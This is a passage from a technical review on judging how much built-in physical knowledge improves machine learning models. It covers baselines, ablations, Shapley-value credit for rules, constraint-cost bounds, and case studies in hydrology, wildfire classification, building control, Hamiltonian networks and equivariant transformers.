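Test data can also leak into a model through the theory. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review of methods for predicting when machines will fail, describes a study that fitted two laws of material fatigue to the complete data set before splitting it into training and test data. The fitted laws therefore contained information about the test cases that the purely data-driven model never had. Fitting k to all forty years of reservoir records and then testing on the last ten would be the same mistake. According to the review, many studies also run no ablation, so it is unclear whether the physics or extra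 tuning produced the gain, and almost none measure the drawbacks of adding physics.

How much the theory improves predictions can depend heavily on the amount of training data. At Lake Mendota, pretraining halved the network's error when it was fine-tuned on 16 measurements but barely changed the error when it was fine-tuned on all of them. *Knowledge Enhanced Neural Networks for relational domains* (2022) reports that adding logical rules to a classifier also helped less as the training data grew. A network with the rules and 25% of the data was about as accurate as a plain network with 50%. Expressing the benefit as data saved, as this comparison does, makes it easier to weigh against the cost of collecting more measurements.

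The measured gain also depends on the range of the test data. If the training record covers storage between 50 and 150 mm, a network can learn the drainage rule in that range from the data alone, and Q = S/k adds little. The network has no training data near 300 mm, so a test there could show a large gain from the equation, or a large loss if the real reservoir drains differently when it is very full.

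### How weak baselines inflate a gain

The model without the theory also has to be a good one. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined a related problem, the use of neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods can. They set two rules for a fair comparison. The first is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver can run many times faster on a coarse grid than on a fine one but gives a less accurate answer. The second is to choose a numerical method that is efficient for the problem.

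McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles, published up to April 2023, that compared speed. Of these, 76 claimed to beat the standard method, and 60 of the 76 (79%) clearly broke at least one of the rules. When they were unsure, they counted a rule as kept. They also repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, and the numerical method did better in seven. Against the stronger baseline, the speed-up in the most cited article fell from as much as 1,000 times to 7 times. The second most cited article reported a network 24 times faster than the solver, but the network was 10 times slower in the repeated comparison.

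Selective reporting makes the published record look even better. In a random sample of 60 articles that used physics-informed neural networks, which solve such equations far more slowly than standard methods, McGreivy and Hakim found that only 8% mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard solver. Their main review excluded physics-informed networks, and it covers speed against a solver rather than accuracy with and without a theory. But anyone comparing their own method with a rival has the same incentive to tune their own more carefully.

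Later audits suggest the problem persists, though at varying rates. *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026) applies the two rules to topology optimization, in which an algorithm decides where to place material in a structure. Of 28 speed claims, 8 (29%) relied on comparisons between designs of unequal quality. With so few claims, the true share could be anywhere from 13% to 49%. No claim failed the efficiency rule, but many articles gave too little detail about the classical solver to judge its efficiency.

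In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington (2026) had a language model build simple baselines for 36 prediction tasks. The tasks came from studies in *Nature*, *Science* and the Cell family of journals that had each introduced a new deep learning method. The baselines recovered a median of 95.5% of the gap between a trivial predictor and the published model. For example, if predicting the mean flow gave an NSE of 0 and the published network scored 0.80, a baseline that recovered that much would score 0.76. In 12 of the 36 studies, the median simple baseline equalled or beat the deep model. Adding theory to a poorly built network can also look more useful than it is, because better tuning might have given the same improvement.

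### Sharing the gain among several rules

Model builders often add several pieces of knowledge at once and want to know how much each one reduces the error. Suppose the error is 10 with no rules, 8 with rule A, 7 with rule B and 6 with both. Rule A removes 2 units of error if it is added first, but only 1 if rule B is already there. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its players, averages each rule's reduction over all the orders in which the rules could be added, which gives 1.5 units for rule A.

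| Order of adding | Error removed by A | Error removed by B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | 10 − 8 = 2 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| B, then A | 7 − 6 = 1 | 10 − 7 = 3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The two values add up to 4, the total reduction. Used alone, one rule would remove 2 units and the other 3. These add up to more than 4, so the rules partly replace each other.

Yang and Ren (2020), in *A Quantitative Perspective on Values of Domain Knowledge for Machine Learning*, applied this idea to knowledge. If V(K) is the improvement that a set of rules K brings, the value of rule i among N rules is

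value(i) = (1/N) × sum over sets K without i of [V(K and i) − V(K)] / (number of such sets of the same size as K)

The formula has properties one would want in a fair division. The values add up to the total improvement, two interchangeable rules get equal values, and a rule that never changes the result gets zero. But the builder has to train a model for every combination of rules, which means 8 models for three rules and 1,024 for ten. For larger sets, Yang and Ren propose sampling random orders of the rules and averaging over them.

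One study trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using 100 labelled images, nearly 60,000 unlabelled ones and up to three rules. The first rule was that each image shows exactly one digit. The other two specified whether each unlabelled image's digit was between 0 and 3, and whether it was between 0 and 6. Each rule added a penalty to the loss, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the rule being true. Accuracy rose from 83.7% with no rules to 97.8% with all three.

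Yang and Ren also repeated the experiment after making the last rule wrong for 10% of the unlabelled images. Their accuracies give these Shapley values, in percentage points:

| Rule | All rules correct | Last rule wrong for 10% of images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly one digit per image | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Between 0 and 3, or not | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Between 0 and 6, or not | 8.0 | 6.7 |

Even with its errors, the last rule improved predictions more than the correct rule about the digits 0 to 3. One reason may be that it separates 4 from 9, which look alike in handwriting. The other rules helped slightly more when this one became less reliable, since it left them more to improve.

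On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one rule stated that each photograph has one label, and the other two stated whether it shows an animal and whether it shows a mammal. The rules' values were 0.8, 2.3 and 3.3 points, respectively. Yang and Ren report one accuracy for each combination of rules and no spread between runs, so the smallest values could be noise. Most of their rules also act as partial labels for individual images, so they are more like extra data than scientific laws.

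A rule's Shapley value depends on the other rules in the model, so reading it as a property of the rule alone can be misleading. If a builder adds the same rule twice under two names, each copy gets half the credit. Conversely, some rules are useful only together. On the reservoir's first day, storage was 100 mm, 10 mm of rain fell and 2 mm evaporated. The water balance alone shows only that the next day's storage and the outflow must add up to 108 mm. The drainage rule alone gives an outflow of 5 mm but doesn't determine the next day's storage. Together, the two rules give a storage of 103 mm. A builder who tested them one at a time might therefore discard both.

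Xu, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Worth of knowledge in deep learning*, found several effects between data and knowledge, including dependence, synergy and substitution. Rules A and B show substitution, and the two reservoir rules show synergy. Dependence means that a piece of knowledge may be worth something only when the model already has something else. Their framework works with many kinds of network, and they use it to study how the worth of knowledge changes with the amount of data and the range over which the model has to predict. It can also help identify improper knowledge, meaning rules that a builder should leave out.

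### How far the knowledge is from the data

von Rueden, Garcke and Bauckhage (2023), in *How Does Knowledge Injection Help in Informed Machine Learning?*, turn the dependence on data volume into a single number. They draw the performance p of each model against the number of training examples n and take the area between the two curves:

gain = ∫ [p(n) with knowledge − p(n) without knowledge] dn

Suppose a plain network for the reservoir reaches an NSE of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 with one, two and four years of data, and the same network with the theory reaches 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The differences are 0.4, 0.1 and 0. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area between the curves of 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35, or an average gain of about 0.12 over the three-year range. The average depends heavily on the range. If the builder extended the comparison to forty years and the curves stayed together, the average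 gain would be less than 0.01.

They therefore recommend also reporting the gain at the smallest and largest amounts of data, and how much less data the informed model needs to reach a chosen score. They apply all these measures to accuracy on data like the training data, accuracy on data unlike it, and agreement with the knowledge. They also list training time, model size and interpretability, though they know of no settled way to measure interpretability.

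We can write both the knowledge and the process that produced the data as functions and measure how far apart they are. For example, if a reservoir with storage S drains at S/25 a day, the rule S/20 is off by 1 mm a day when S is 100 mm. Von Rueden and colleagues also conjecture that knowledge improves ordinary test scores most when it is close to the training data. Under new conditions, it should help most when it is close to the new data and the new data are far from the training data.

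To test this, they made a toy classification problem with three clusters of points on a plane. The knowledge was a second, tighter set of clusters, like the ideal form of a traffic sign next to photographs of real signs. They moved the knowledge and the out-of-distribution test points away from the training data in steps of 0.25, up to a distance of 3.5. At each position, they trained a small network ten times on each of six amounts of data. They either mixed the knowledge in with the data or pretrained the network on it.

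Both conjectures held, but the experiment made this fairly easy. Its knowledge consists of example points, and placing them near the test data amounts to training on something like the test data. Measuring the distance is much harder for a conservation law, because the law may be exact while the flows the builder puts into it are wrong.

### Why a constraint can look free

A theory can also make predictions less accurate, and researchers sometimes report a small loss as evidence that respecting physics costs little. Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, shows that for many constraints the loss has a ceiling that may have nothing to do with whether the physics is right. His main case is a monotone constraint, which requires the prediction never to fall, or never to rise, as some input increases. Let F be all the models a builder could train, M those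 that satisfy the constraint, and D those that ignore the constrained inputs altogether. The proof takes three steps:

1. A model that ignores an input gives the same prediction when that input increases, so it satisfies the constraint, and every model in D is also in M.
2. The best model in a larger set is at least as good as the best in a smaller one, so lowest error in F ≤ lowest error in M ≤ lowest error in D.
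3. Subtracting the lowest error in F gives 0 ≤ cost of the constraint ≤ cost of dropping the inputs.

Researchers already run ablations, which measure how much worse a model predicts when inputs are dropped. The proof works for any score and for a constraint in either direction, including the wrong one. Suppose a model predicts the reservoir's outflow from storage, yesterday's outflow and the weather. Yesterday's outflow and the weather are enough for a perfect prediction, so dropping storage doesn't make the best model any worse. A builder could therefore impose the false constraint that outflow falls as storage rises, and the best constrained model would still be perfect because it could ignore storage.

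The ceiling also applies to penalties of any weight, as long as a model that ignores the inputs incurs no penalty. The density rule for lakes meets this condition, since a model that ignores depth predicts a uniform lake, which satisfies the rule. A water balance does not, because a model that ignores rain violates the balance whenever it rains. The theorem is therefore narrower than the phrase "physics prior" in the title.

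### The wildfire experiment

Kriuk measured these quantities on 26,681 fire records from Eurasia. The models assigned each fire to one of three classes, ordered by severity: 333 controlled burns, 2,711 uncontrolled burns and 23,637 wildfires. He scored them with macro-F1, which gives the classes equal weight. A perfect model scores 1, and always answering "wildfire" scores 0.313. The inputs were temperature, humidity, wind, rain, latitude and longitude. Textbook physics suggests that severity should rise with temperature and wind and fall with humidity and rain. The models were ensembles of decision trees, with hard constraints on the direction of each weather input's effect and none on the coordinates. In the version that provides most of the headline figures, the directions came from each training set and usually matched the textbook ones.

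The difficulty of the test depends on how the data are split. A random split puts neighbouring fires in both the training and the test data. Stricter splits hold out whole blocks of the map. A 2° block spans roughly 220 km from north to south.

| Test split | No constraint | Constrained | Coordinates only | Cost of constraint | Cost of dropping weather |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.832 | 0.784 | 0.703 | 0.0473 | 0.1288 |
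| Same location kept together | 0.831 | 0.776 | 0.715 | 0.0555 | 0.1165 |
| 1° blocks | 0.653 | 0.608 | 0.559 | 0.0456 | 0.0942 |
| 2° blocks | 0.603 | 0.585 | 0.560 | 0.0179 | 0.0427 |
| 5° blocks | 0.585 | 0.563 | 0.567 | 0.0229 | 0.0184 |
| 10° blocks | 0.522 | 0.536 | 0.517 | −0.0139 | 0.0050 |

The constraint worsened predictions by less than the theorem's ceiling on both the random split and the 2° blocks. On the random split it worsened them by 0.0473, against a ceiling of 0.1288, and on the 2° blocks by 0.0179, against a ceiling of 0.0427. Kriuk's summary quotes the 0.0473 from the random split alongside the 0.0427 from the 2° blocks, which makes the data appear to contradict the theorem.

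The ceiling falls as the blocks grow because weather patterns learned in one region help less in a distant one. A researcher who used only large blocks would find that the constraint barely worsens predictions, but would find the same for any other constraint on the weather.

Coordinates also hide how much the constraint lowers the score. On the random split, adding the constraint to a model with weather but no coordinates lowered its score from 0.736 to 0.389, a drop of 0.3470. The drop was only 0.0473 when the model could also use latitude and longitude, because location provides much of the same information as weather. With 2° blocks, coordinates alone reached 92.9% of the full model's score. That percentage slightly overstates their contribution, because always answering "wildfire" already reaches about half of the full model's score. Coordinates supplied about 85% of the full model's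 gain over that baseline.

The constraint makes predictions much worse when the model has no coordinates, which suggests that it describes these data poorly. This may be because the classes partly record the kind of fire. People choose the weather in which they light a controlled burn, so the class need not become steadily more severe as the weather gets hotter and drier.

Two rows of the table break the expected order. With 5° blocks, the constraint hurt performance more than dropping the weather did, and with 10° blocks, the constrained model beat the unconstrained one. The theorem concerns the best model of each kind, and training on a finite sample does not always find it. Kriuk uses these failures to measure noise. In 18 of 318 comparisons where the more flexible model could have copied the other, it did worse. The largest such gap, 0.0220, came from adding sunlight as an input and requiring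 severity to decrease with it, although the model could have ignored sunlight.

Kriuk treats 0.0220 as a noise floor and does not interpret any smaller drop in performance, which rules out the 0.0179 for 2° blocks. For the 5° and 10° blocks, the ceiling is below the floor, so no experiment of this kind could have measured how much any constraint on the weather reduced performance. He recommends first training two models, one with all inputs and one without the inputs to be constrained, and stopping if the gap between them is below the floor. All of his models used the same random seed, so 0.0220 is probably too low, and using more seeds might have ruled out more of the results.

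Kriuk then checked whether the unconstrained model followed the textbook directions anyway. He raised and lowered each weather input slightly, by 5% of its interquartile range, and counted how often the prediction moved in the wrong direction, ignoring negligible movements. The violation rate was 48%, about what a coin toss would give. Enforcing the textbook directions cost 0.0501 on the random split and 0.0143 with 2° blocks. (The 0.0473 that the summary sets beside the 48% is the cost of the directions learned from the data, which the unconstrained model violated about 50% of the time.)

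Kriuk proves that the violation rate and the accuracy lost by enforcing the physics do not determine each other. If the right class depends only on location, one can add an effect of temperature in the wrong direction that is too small ever to change the predicted class. The violation rate can then be close to 100%, although accuracy stays the same and enforcing the correct direction does not reduce it. A researcher who saw only the violation rate might conclude that the model had failed to learn the physics, while one who saw only the accuracy lost with 2° blocks might conclude that enforcing the physics does not reduce accuracy.

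### When physics changes the behaviour but not the accuracy

An experiment on building control shows the same separation in a setting where the model's behaviour matters. Jiang, Wang and Dong (2025), in *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, predicted the air temperature of a student office in Syracuse, New York, for the next 24 hours in 15-minute steps. They wanted to use the model to train an automatic controller for heating and cooling. The controller learns by trying actions in the model, so the model has to respond correctly to actions rarely taken in the real building.

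They compared an LSTM with four versions of a modular network that follows the room's heat balance. Separate parts of the network estimate the effects of the heating or cooling system and of weather and occupants, and another part converts the total into a change in temperature. The first version had only this structure. The second added a penalty on errors in the step-to-step temperature changes, the third instead added a hard constraint that more heating can never lower the predicted temperature, and the fourth added both. The team trained each model 30 times on 7, 30, 90, 180 and 300 days of data and tested it on August 2024.

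For each rule they used a measure of importance from Xu, Chen and Zhang's work:

importance = log₁₀(error without the rule) − log₁₀(error with the rule)

A rule that halves the error scores 0.30, and one that changes nothing scores zero. When importance was measured by accuracy, the physical rules had a median score of about zero. The LSTM was generally slightly more accurate, although the single most accurate model was a modular network. Which modular network did well depended on the random start, so the best of 30 runs is a poor guide to the next one. The LSTM also did well with only 7 days of data. Jiang and colleagues think this is because the office's temperature was so stable that an average pattern predicted it well.

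To measure consistency, they changed the heating or cooling power to five levels between −4 and 4 kW and added up the cases in which the predicted temperature moved the wrong way. Models with the hard constraint had no violations, as their structure guarantees. The LSTM's violations increased with more training data, perhaps because a longer record mixes more weather patterns with the effects of the heating system. The modular structure alone made consistency worse with 7 days of data and better with more. The penalty on temperature changes usually made consistency worse, so a rule that looks physically sensible can still lead training away from the correct response.

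Counting violations is a lenient test because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, it checks the direction of the response but not its size. In one example, the LSTM matched the measured temperature closely, yet its predictions hardly changed when the power went from 4 kW of heating to 4 kW of cooling. A model with a completely flat response would have no violations, but a controller relying on it would treat heating and cooling as having the same effect.

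The team trained a controller on the constrained model and ran it in the office, where it reduced the heating and cooling load by about 31% compared with a conventional control sequence. They did not train a second controller on the LSTM, so the result does not show whether the constraint contributed to the saving. Comparing the two controllers would have measured how much the constraint helps with control, the task the model was built for, whereas one-day-ahead accuracy measures only how well the model predicts.

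A gain in accuracy doesn't show that a model obeys the theory either. On Mille Lacs, using GLM's simulated temperatures made the 2017 lake network more accurate, but density violations were almost as common as before. Similarly, a network pretrained on simulations of the reservoir could predict the outflow better than one without pretraining and still violate the water balance. The pretraining would get full credit under a score based on outflow.

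## Finding which part of an encoded theory produces the gain

Comparing a model with and without a theory measures the effect of everything that came with the theory. Suppose a plain network predicts the reservoir's outflow with a typical error of 0.60 mm a day, and a mass-conserving network with an error of 0.50 mm. Besides conserving water, the second network cannot predict a negative outflow and treats rain as the only water coming in. If the builder gives the plain network a non-negative output and its error falls to 0.52 mm, conservation and the other differences together explain only the remaining 0.02 mm.

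To find which part of a theory produces a gain, the builder lists the theory's assumptions, adds each one alone to the plain model or removes only that one from the full model, and trains and tests every version in the same way. Testing every combination would also reveal assumptions that help only together, as Shapley values do for sets of rules. Four assumptions would require 16 models, and none of the studies below tests every combination.

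The versions should also have similar capacity, because a bigger network can do better without any help from theory. The number of cells is a poor measure of size. Li and Zhao (2024), in *Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network*, compared an ordinary LSTM with 50 cells and a mass-conserving LSTM (MC-LSTM) with 20, and both had about 11,400 weights. The MC-LSTM needs weights to compute each of the 400 entries in the matrix that moves water among its 20 stores.

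### Four assumptions in a Hamiltonian network

Hamiltonian networks learn an energy function and derive the motion from it. Greydanus and colleagues found that these networks predicted the motion of orbiting bodies far better than ordinary networks did, and the usual explanation was that they conserve energy. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) listed four assumptions built into such a network.

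| Assumption | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Rates of change | The network predicts how fast the state is changing, and a solver adds up the changes over time |
| Second-order structure | Position changes only through velocity, and forces act only on the velocity |
| Energy conservation | The learned energy stays constant along every predicted path |
| Symplectic structure | A patch of possible states, plotted by position and momentum, keeps its area as it moves |

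Their baseline was a neural ODE, an ordinary network that outputs rates of change, which a solver integrates. It makes only the first assumption, which every model in the comparison shared, so the experiments do not measure what that assumption contributes. The team tested the models on frictionless simulations of chains of pendulums and pendulums on springs, and scored predictions over runs 20 times as long as those used in training.

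### Why a conserved energy can be the wrong one

Training compares motions, which depend only on the slopes of the energy, so it never checks the learned energy against the true one. Small errors in slope can add up. If the learned energy rises too steeply by 0.01 for every unit of distance, the two energies differ by 0.1 after 10 units. A path that keeps the learned energy constant over that distance then changes the true energy by 0.1.

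Gruver and colleagues also derived how fast the true energy can drift. Let H be the true energy and e the error in the predicted rates of change. Along a predicted path,

dH/dt = ∇H · (true rates + e) = ∇H · e

because the true rates leave the energy unchanged. Over a time T, this gives

energy error ≤ T × (largest e) × (steepest slope of H)

The bound applies to any model, Hamiltonian or not, and depends on how accurate the predicted rates are. In the experiments, the energy error of both kinds of network grew roughly in proportion to time.

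The team then plotted each network's energy error against its prediction error, across systems and random starts. Hamiltonian networks and neural ODEs scattered around the same line, where the two relative errors are equal. The Hamiltonian networks predicted better and so had smaller energy errors, but a neural ODE with the same prediction error conserved energy about as well. A Hamiltonian network's energy conservation therefore looks like a result of its accurate predictions rather than their cause.

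The derivation still allows Hamiltonian networks one possible advantage, a limit on their energy error. In a bounded region, the learned and true energies can differ by at most the slope error times the distance across the region. A neural ODE's energy error has no such limit. The spring with a slightly wrong learned energy fit this pattern, since its error repeated on each swing without growing. The limit might start to matter in runs much longer than the ones Gruver and colleagues tested.

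### The symplectic penalty

Symplectic structure is hard to separate from energy conservation, because a system whose motion is symplectic always has an energy function that it conserves. Gruver and colleagues got around this by working with a neural ODE, which has no energy function inside it. For a single position q and momentum p, the motion is symplectic when

∂(dq/dt)/∂q + ∂(dp/dt)/∂p = 0

A frictionless spring has dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q, so ∂(dq/dt)/∂q and ∂(dp/dt)/∂p are both zero. Adding friction, with dp/dt = −q − 0.1p, makes their sum −0.1, and the area of a patch of states shrinks as the spring comes to rest. In a Hamiltonian system the sum must be zero, and the team added the squared violation of the general form of this condition to the training loss. A neural ODE that satisfied it exactly would be a Hamiltonian system, even though it was not designed to learn an energy function.

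Even with the best penalty weight, long predictions barely improved. Networks with very low violations predicted no better than the rest, and in some systems they predicted worse. Because the penalty is a soft constraint, the experiment doesn't show whether exact symplectic structure would help. But if symplectic structure produced most of the gain, networks that nearly satisfied it should have shown some of that gain.

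### Telling the network that velocity changes position

Most mechanical systems have an energy that splits into kinetic and potential parts. Later Hamiltonian networks build in this split, H = p²/(2m) + V(q) for one particle of mass m, and Hamilton's equations then give

dq/dt = p/m
dp/dt = −dV/dq

The upper equation only sets the rate of change of position equal to the velocity. A plain neural ODE has to learn this relation from data. If it learns dq/dt = 1.02 p/m, every predicted position drifts, even when the forces are exactly right.

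Gruver and colleagues gave a neural ODE the equation that sets the rate of change of position equal to velocity, so its network had to learn only the acceleration. They also removed this equation from Hamiltonian networks by having them learn the Hamiltonian without splitting it into kinetic and potential energy. Both kinds of network did much better with the equation. The neural ODE that had it came close to the Hamiltonian networks, and matched them on many systems, although it was not constrained to conserve energy or be symplectic.

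The gap stayed open for pendulum chains described by angles. For two links of unit mass and length, with d the difference between the angles θ₁ and θ₂ and g the strength of gravity, the energy is

H = (p₁² − 2p₁p₂ cos d + 2p₂²) / (2(2 − cos² d)) − 2g cos θ₁ − g cos θ₂

A Hamiltonian network has to learn only this function. A second-order network has to learn the accelerations, which come from differentiating it and contain many more terms because d appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Gruver and colleagues think the simpler target explains the Hamiltonian network's advantage. Consistent with this, the gap vanished for spring pendulums described by x and y coordinates, where the energy and the accelerations are about equally complicated. The advantage in angular coordinates therefore comes from the simplicity of the function the network has to learn, which nobody had listed among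 the physical assumptions.

The second-order equation also suits systems whose energy changes. On pendulums with drag, the second-order neural ODE nearly matched a Hamiltonian network extended with a term for outside forces, while using far fewer weights. On simulated walking and hopping robots, whose motors and ground contacts change their energy, the second-order neural ODE did best, and the Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on every robot.

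The result has exceptions even among frictionless systems. On a pendulum swinging near magnets and on a spinning rotor, the plain neural ODE beat both of the more structured models. Gruver and colleagues suspect that training was unstable on these two systems. Their evidence for second-order structure is strong for the mechanical systems they tested, but it does not extend to systems such as lakes or catchments, which have no natural velocity to give the model.

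### What strict mass conservation does to river-flow predictions

In Frame and colleagues' experiment, forcing the water balance to close lowered the LSTM's median NSE by at most 0.01. By this measure, closure accounts for less than a tenth of the gap between the LSTM and the process-based Sacramento model.

Closure appears to reduce performance more by their other measure, mutual information, which is how much a model's predictions reduce the uncertainty about the observed flow. Pooled over all basins, it was 0.40 for the LSTM, 0.37 for the MC-LSTM and 0.33 for the Sacramento model with the Daymet rainfall record, and 0.39, 0.37 and 0.34 with the NLDAS record. By this measure, closure accounts for roughly two fifths of the gap between the LSTM and the Sacramento model. Frame and colleagues conclude that closure explains only a small part of the gap, which the NSE results support much better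 than the mutual information results do.

The medians also do not show how the models differ from basin to basin. The Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE) combines correlation, bias and variability into a score with a maximum of 1. With Daymet, the LSTM had the higher KGE in 323 basins and the MC-LSTM in 208. With NLDAS, the MC-LSTM had the higher KGE in 282 basins and the LSTM in 249.

The MC-LSTM differs from the LSTM in more than conservation, so Frame and colleagues treat the gap in their performance as an upper limit on the harm from closure. The MC-LSTM also assumes that precipitation is the only inflow. In 2025, *A Mass Conservation Relaxed (MCR) LSTM Model for Streamflow Simulation Across CONUS* tested this assumption on 531 American watersheds by letting the cell gain unrecorded water as well as lose it. The relaxed network beat the MC-LSTM, mainly in the Plains and the West, but still trailed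 the ordinary LSTM. Some of the harm therefore came from the precipitation assumption, and the rest could come from any of the other differences.

Results from the Colorado watershed show that the training data can strongly affect which part of a theory produces the gain. Wang and colleagues trained three networks that treat the whole watershed as one unit, first on that watershed's record alone and then on its record combined with those of 531 other watersheds. The figures are NSE at the outlet.

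| Network | Trained on this watershed | Trained on 532 watersheds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Strict conservation | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Relaxed conservation | 0.57 | 0.85 |

The order reverses completely between the local and larger runs, but the length of the weather input changed along with the amount of data. In the local runs, the two conserving networks received 60 days of weather and the LSTM received 180, while all three received 365 days in the larger runs. The 60-day window, which also hurt the strict gridded model, may have caused much of the conserving networks' deficit in the local runs.

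### How the value of conservation changes with data

Li and Zhao kept the networks the same size and varied the length of the record. They trained each model separately on each of 531 American basins, with ten random starts, and added a simple process-based model called EXP-HYDRO to the comparison. It conserves water too, but also specifies how snow melts and stores drain. The table gives the median KGE on 15 later years.

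| Years of training data | LSTM | MC-LSTM | EXP-HYDRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.457 | 0.530 |
| 3 | 0.493 | 0.580 | 0.605 |
| 6 | 0.606 | 0.633 | 0.626 |
| 15 | 0.676 | 0.679 | 0.631 |

With one year of data, replacing the LSTM with the MC-LSTM adds 0.423, and the specific equations add another 0.073. With 15 years, the MC-LSTM adds only 0.003, and the specific equations subtract 0.048. Conservation also made training more repeatable. With one year of data, the typical spread between random starts was 0.146 for the LSTM and 0.044 for the MC-LSTM.

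Conservation may not account for all of the gain of 0.423. An MC-LSTM can never predict a negative flow, or more water than has fallen as rain, and a simple limit on an ordinary LSTM's output might produce part of the same gain. Li and Zhao also used dropout, which randomly switches off connections during training, for the LSTM but not for the MC-LSTM.

In a second experiment, they trained on six of the driest years in each of 475 basins and tested on the wettest. The median KGE was 0.446 for the LSTM, 0.515 for the MC-LSTM and 0.590 for EXP-HYDRO. When they trained on wet years and tested on dry ones, EXP-HYDRO did worst, at 0.489, against 0.538 for the LSTM and 0.576 for the MC-LSTM. The same equations can therefore improve predictions under one change of climate and worsen them under another.

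Which processes help also depends on the basin. Farmani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) added hydrological processes one at a time to a single mass-conserving store. Adding vertical drainage improved predictions in dry and snowy basins but made them worse where rain dominates.

### Whether skill on flawed data is the right yardstick

Frame and colleagues concluded from their experiment that conservation laws may not be a good foundation for hydrological theory at the catchment scale. One reply is that scoring a model against measured flow is the wrong test, because it rewards the model for learning the errors in the data. Suppose 1,000 mm of rain falls in a year and 650 mm reaches the river, but the rainfall record shows 1,100 mm. A network trained on that record learns to predict flow equal to 59% of the recorded rain. Given an accurate record, it would predict only about 590 mm.

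This reply alone does not justify strict conservation, since an MC-LSTM can learn the same wrong share by sending more water through its loss channel. It does show that a good score is weak evidence that a model's water balance is correct. Li and colleagues found that a model leaking 15% of its water scored almost as well as one without a leak. Frame and colleagues accept that some uses require closure, such as a model of the whole Earth, where small unexplained losses from each catchment could eventually remove all the water from the global cycle.

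Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, used a different measure, the response to warming. They trained three networks on watersheds around the Great Lakes: an LSTM, an MC-LSTM, and an MC-LSTM that also tied evaporation to potential evapotranspiration, the amount of water the air could take up from wet ground. All three predicted past river flow much better than three process-based models did.

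They then raised the temperature by 4 °C and left precipitation unchanged. Hydrologists can estimate potential evapotranspiration from temperature alone, which exaggerates the effect of warming, or from the energy available at the surface. A model that has learned what drives evaporation should predict a smaller decline in flow with the energy-based estimate. The process-based models did, with a median decline of 6 to 9%, compared with 17 to 25% with the temperature-based estimate.

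The LSTM's predicted flow fell by 20% even with the energy-based estimate. It had apparently learned to use temperature as a stand-in for evaporation, which works in the historical record because the two rise and fall together. The MC-LSTM's response hardly depended on which estimate it received, so conserving water was not enough for it to learn what drives evaporation. The version with the evaporation rule responded differently to the two estimates, much as the process-based models did. Wi and Steinschneider did not test the rule without conservation, so it is unclear whether the rule depends on conservation. They also had no measurements of the warmer future, so they judged realism against process-based models and earlier research on evaporation.

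### Symmetry built in or learned from transformed data

An equivariant network has a symmetry built into its layers, so a rotated input always gives a correspondingly rotated output. With data augmentation, an ordinary network instead has to learn the symmetry by training on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the data. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on simulated scenes in which 3 to 10 rigid objects fall and collide. Each model received the objects' positions at two moments and predicted their positions at the next.

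Both models were transformers, a general-purpose design that lets every part of the input influence every other part, but only one was equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in space. The team built two other pieces of knowledge into both models, so these could not explain a difference in their results. Predictions did not depend on the order in which a model received the pieces of a scene, and each object had to move as a rigid whole.

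With little data, the equivariant model was much better than the ordinary one. Augmentation closed that gap when the ordinary model trained for thousands of passes, each with fresh transformations. When there was enough data to train in a single pass, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model still had the lower error.

The equivariant model's error also stayed at about half the ordinary model's as the amount of computing grew a thousandfold. The curves that Brehmer and colleagues fitted put the ordinary model's error at about 2.3 times the equivariant model's with the least computing and 1.8 times with the most, but the fits are too uncertain to show whether the advantage was shrinking.

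They measured computing by the number of arithmetic operations, but real training time can differ by a factor of ten between models with the same count. The equivariant model's software was less efficient. According to their fit, ten times as much computing cuts the ordinary model's error by a factor of about 1.9. If the equivariant model took ten times as long to train for the same count, the ordinary model could almost catch up in the same number of hours.

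Equal capacity is also ambiguous here, because each weight in the equivariant model is used in about ten times as many operations. Models with equal numbers of weights would therefore use very different amounts of computing. Brehmer and colleagues instead gave both models the same amount of computing and looked for the best size of each. At small computing budgets, the best equivariant model was much smaller than the other.

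Brehmer and colleagues cite two prominent projects that dropped equivariant layers in favour of augmentation because their developers saw no benefit from the layers. One is AlphaFold 3, the 2024 system that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind, and the other is a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. The experiment with colliding objects does not contradict their choice, because it covers one task and its largest training run used about a millionth of the computation of the largest language models of 2024.

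Built-in symmetry can also be inexact. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) traced violations of equivariance to individual layers, even in networks designed to be equivariant. The main cause was aliasing, which occurs when a signal contains finer detail than the grid can represent. A layer on a grid can handle a shift of one whole point exactly, but a shift of half a point changes which details survive. Model size, the amount of data and the training recipe could all affect learned equivariance more than the architecture did. In every type of model, the symmetry held less well on new data than on the training data.

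Which approach looks better may therefore depend on the test conditions. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) compared two versions of a network that helps draw samples from complicated probability distributions. The version with scale symmetry built in did somewhat worse on the family of distributions used in training but better on modified ones. The version without the symmetry had probably learned the typical scale of the training family, which helped until the scale changed.

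## Testing whether a trained model obeys the theory

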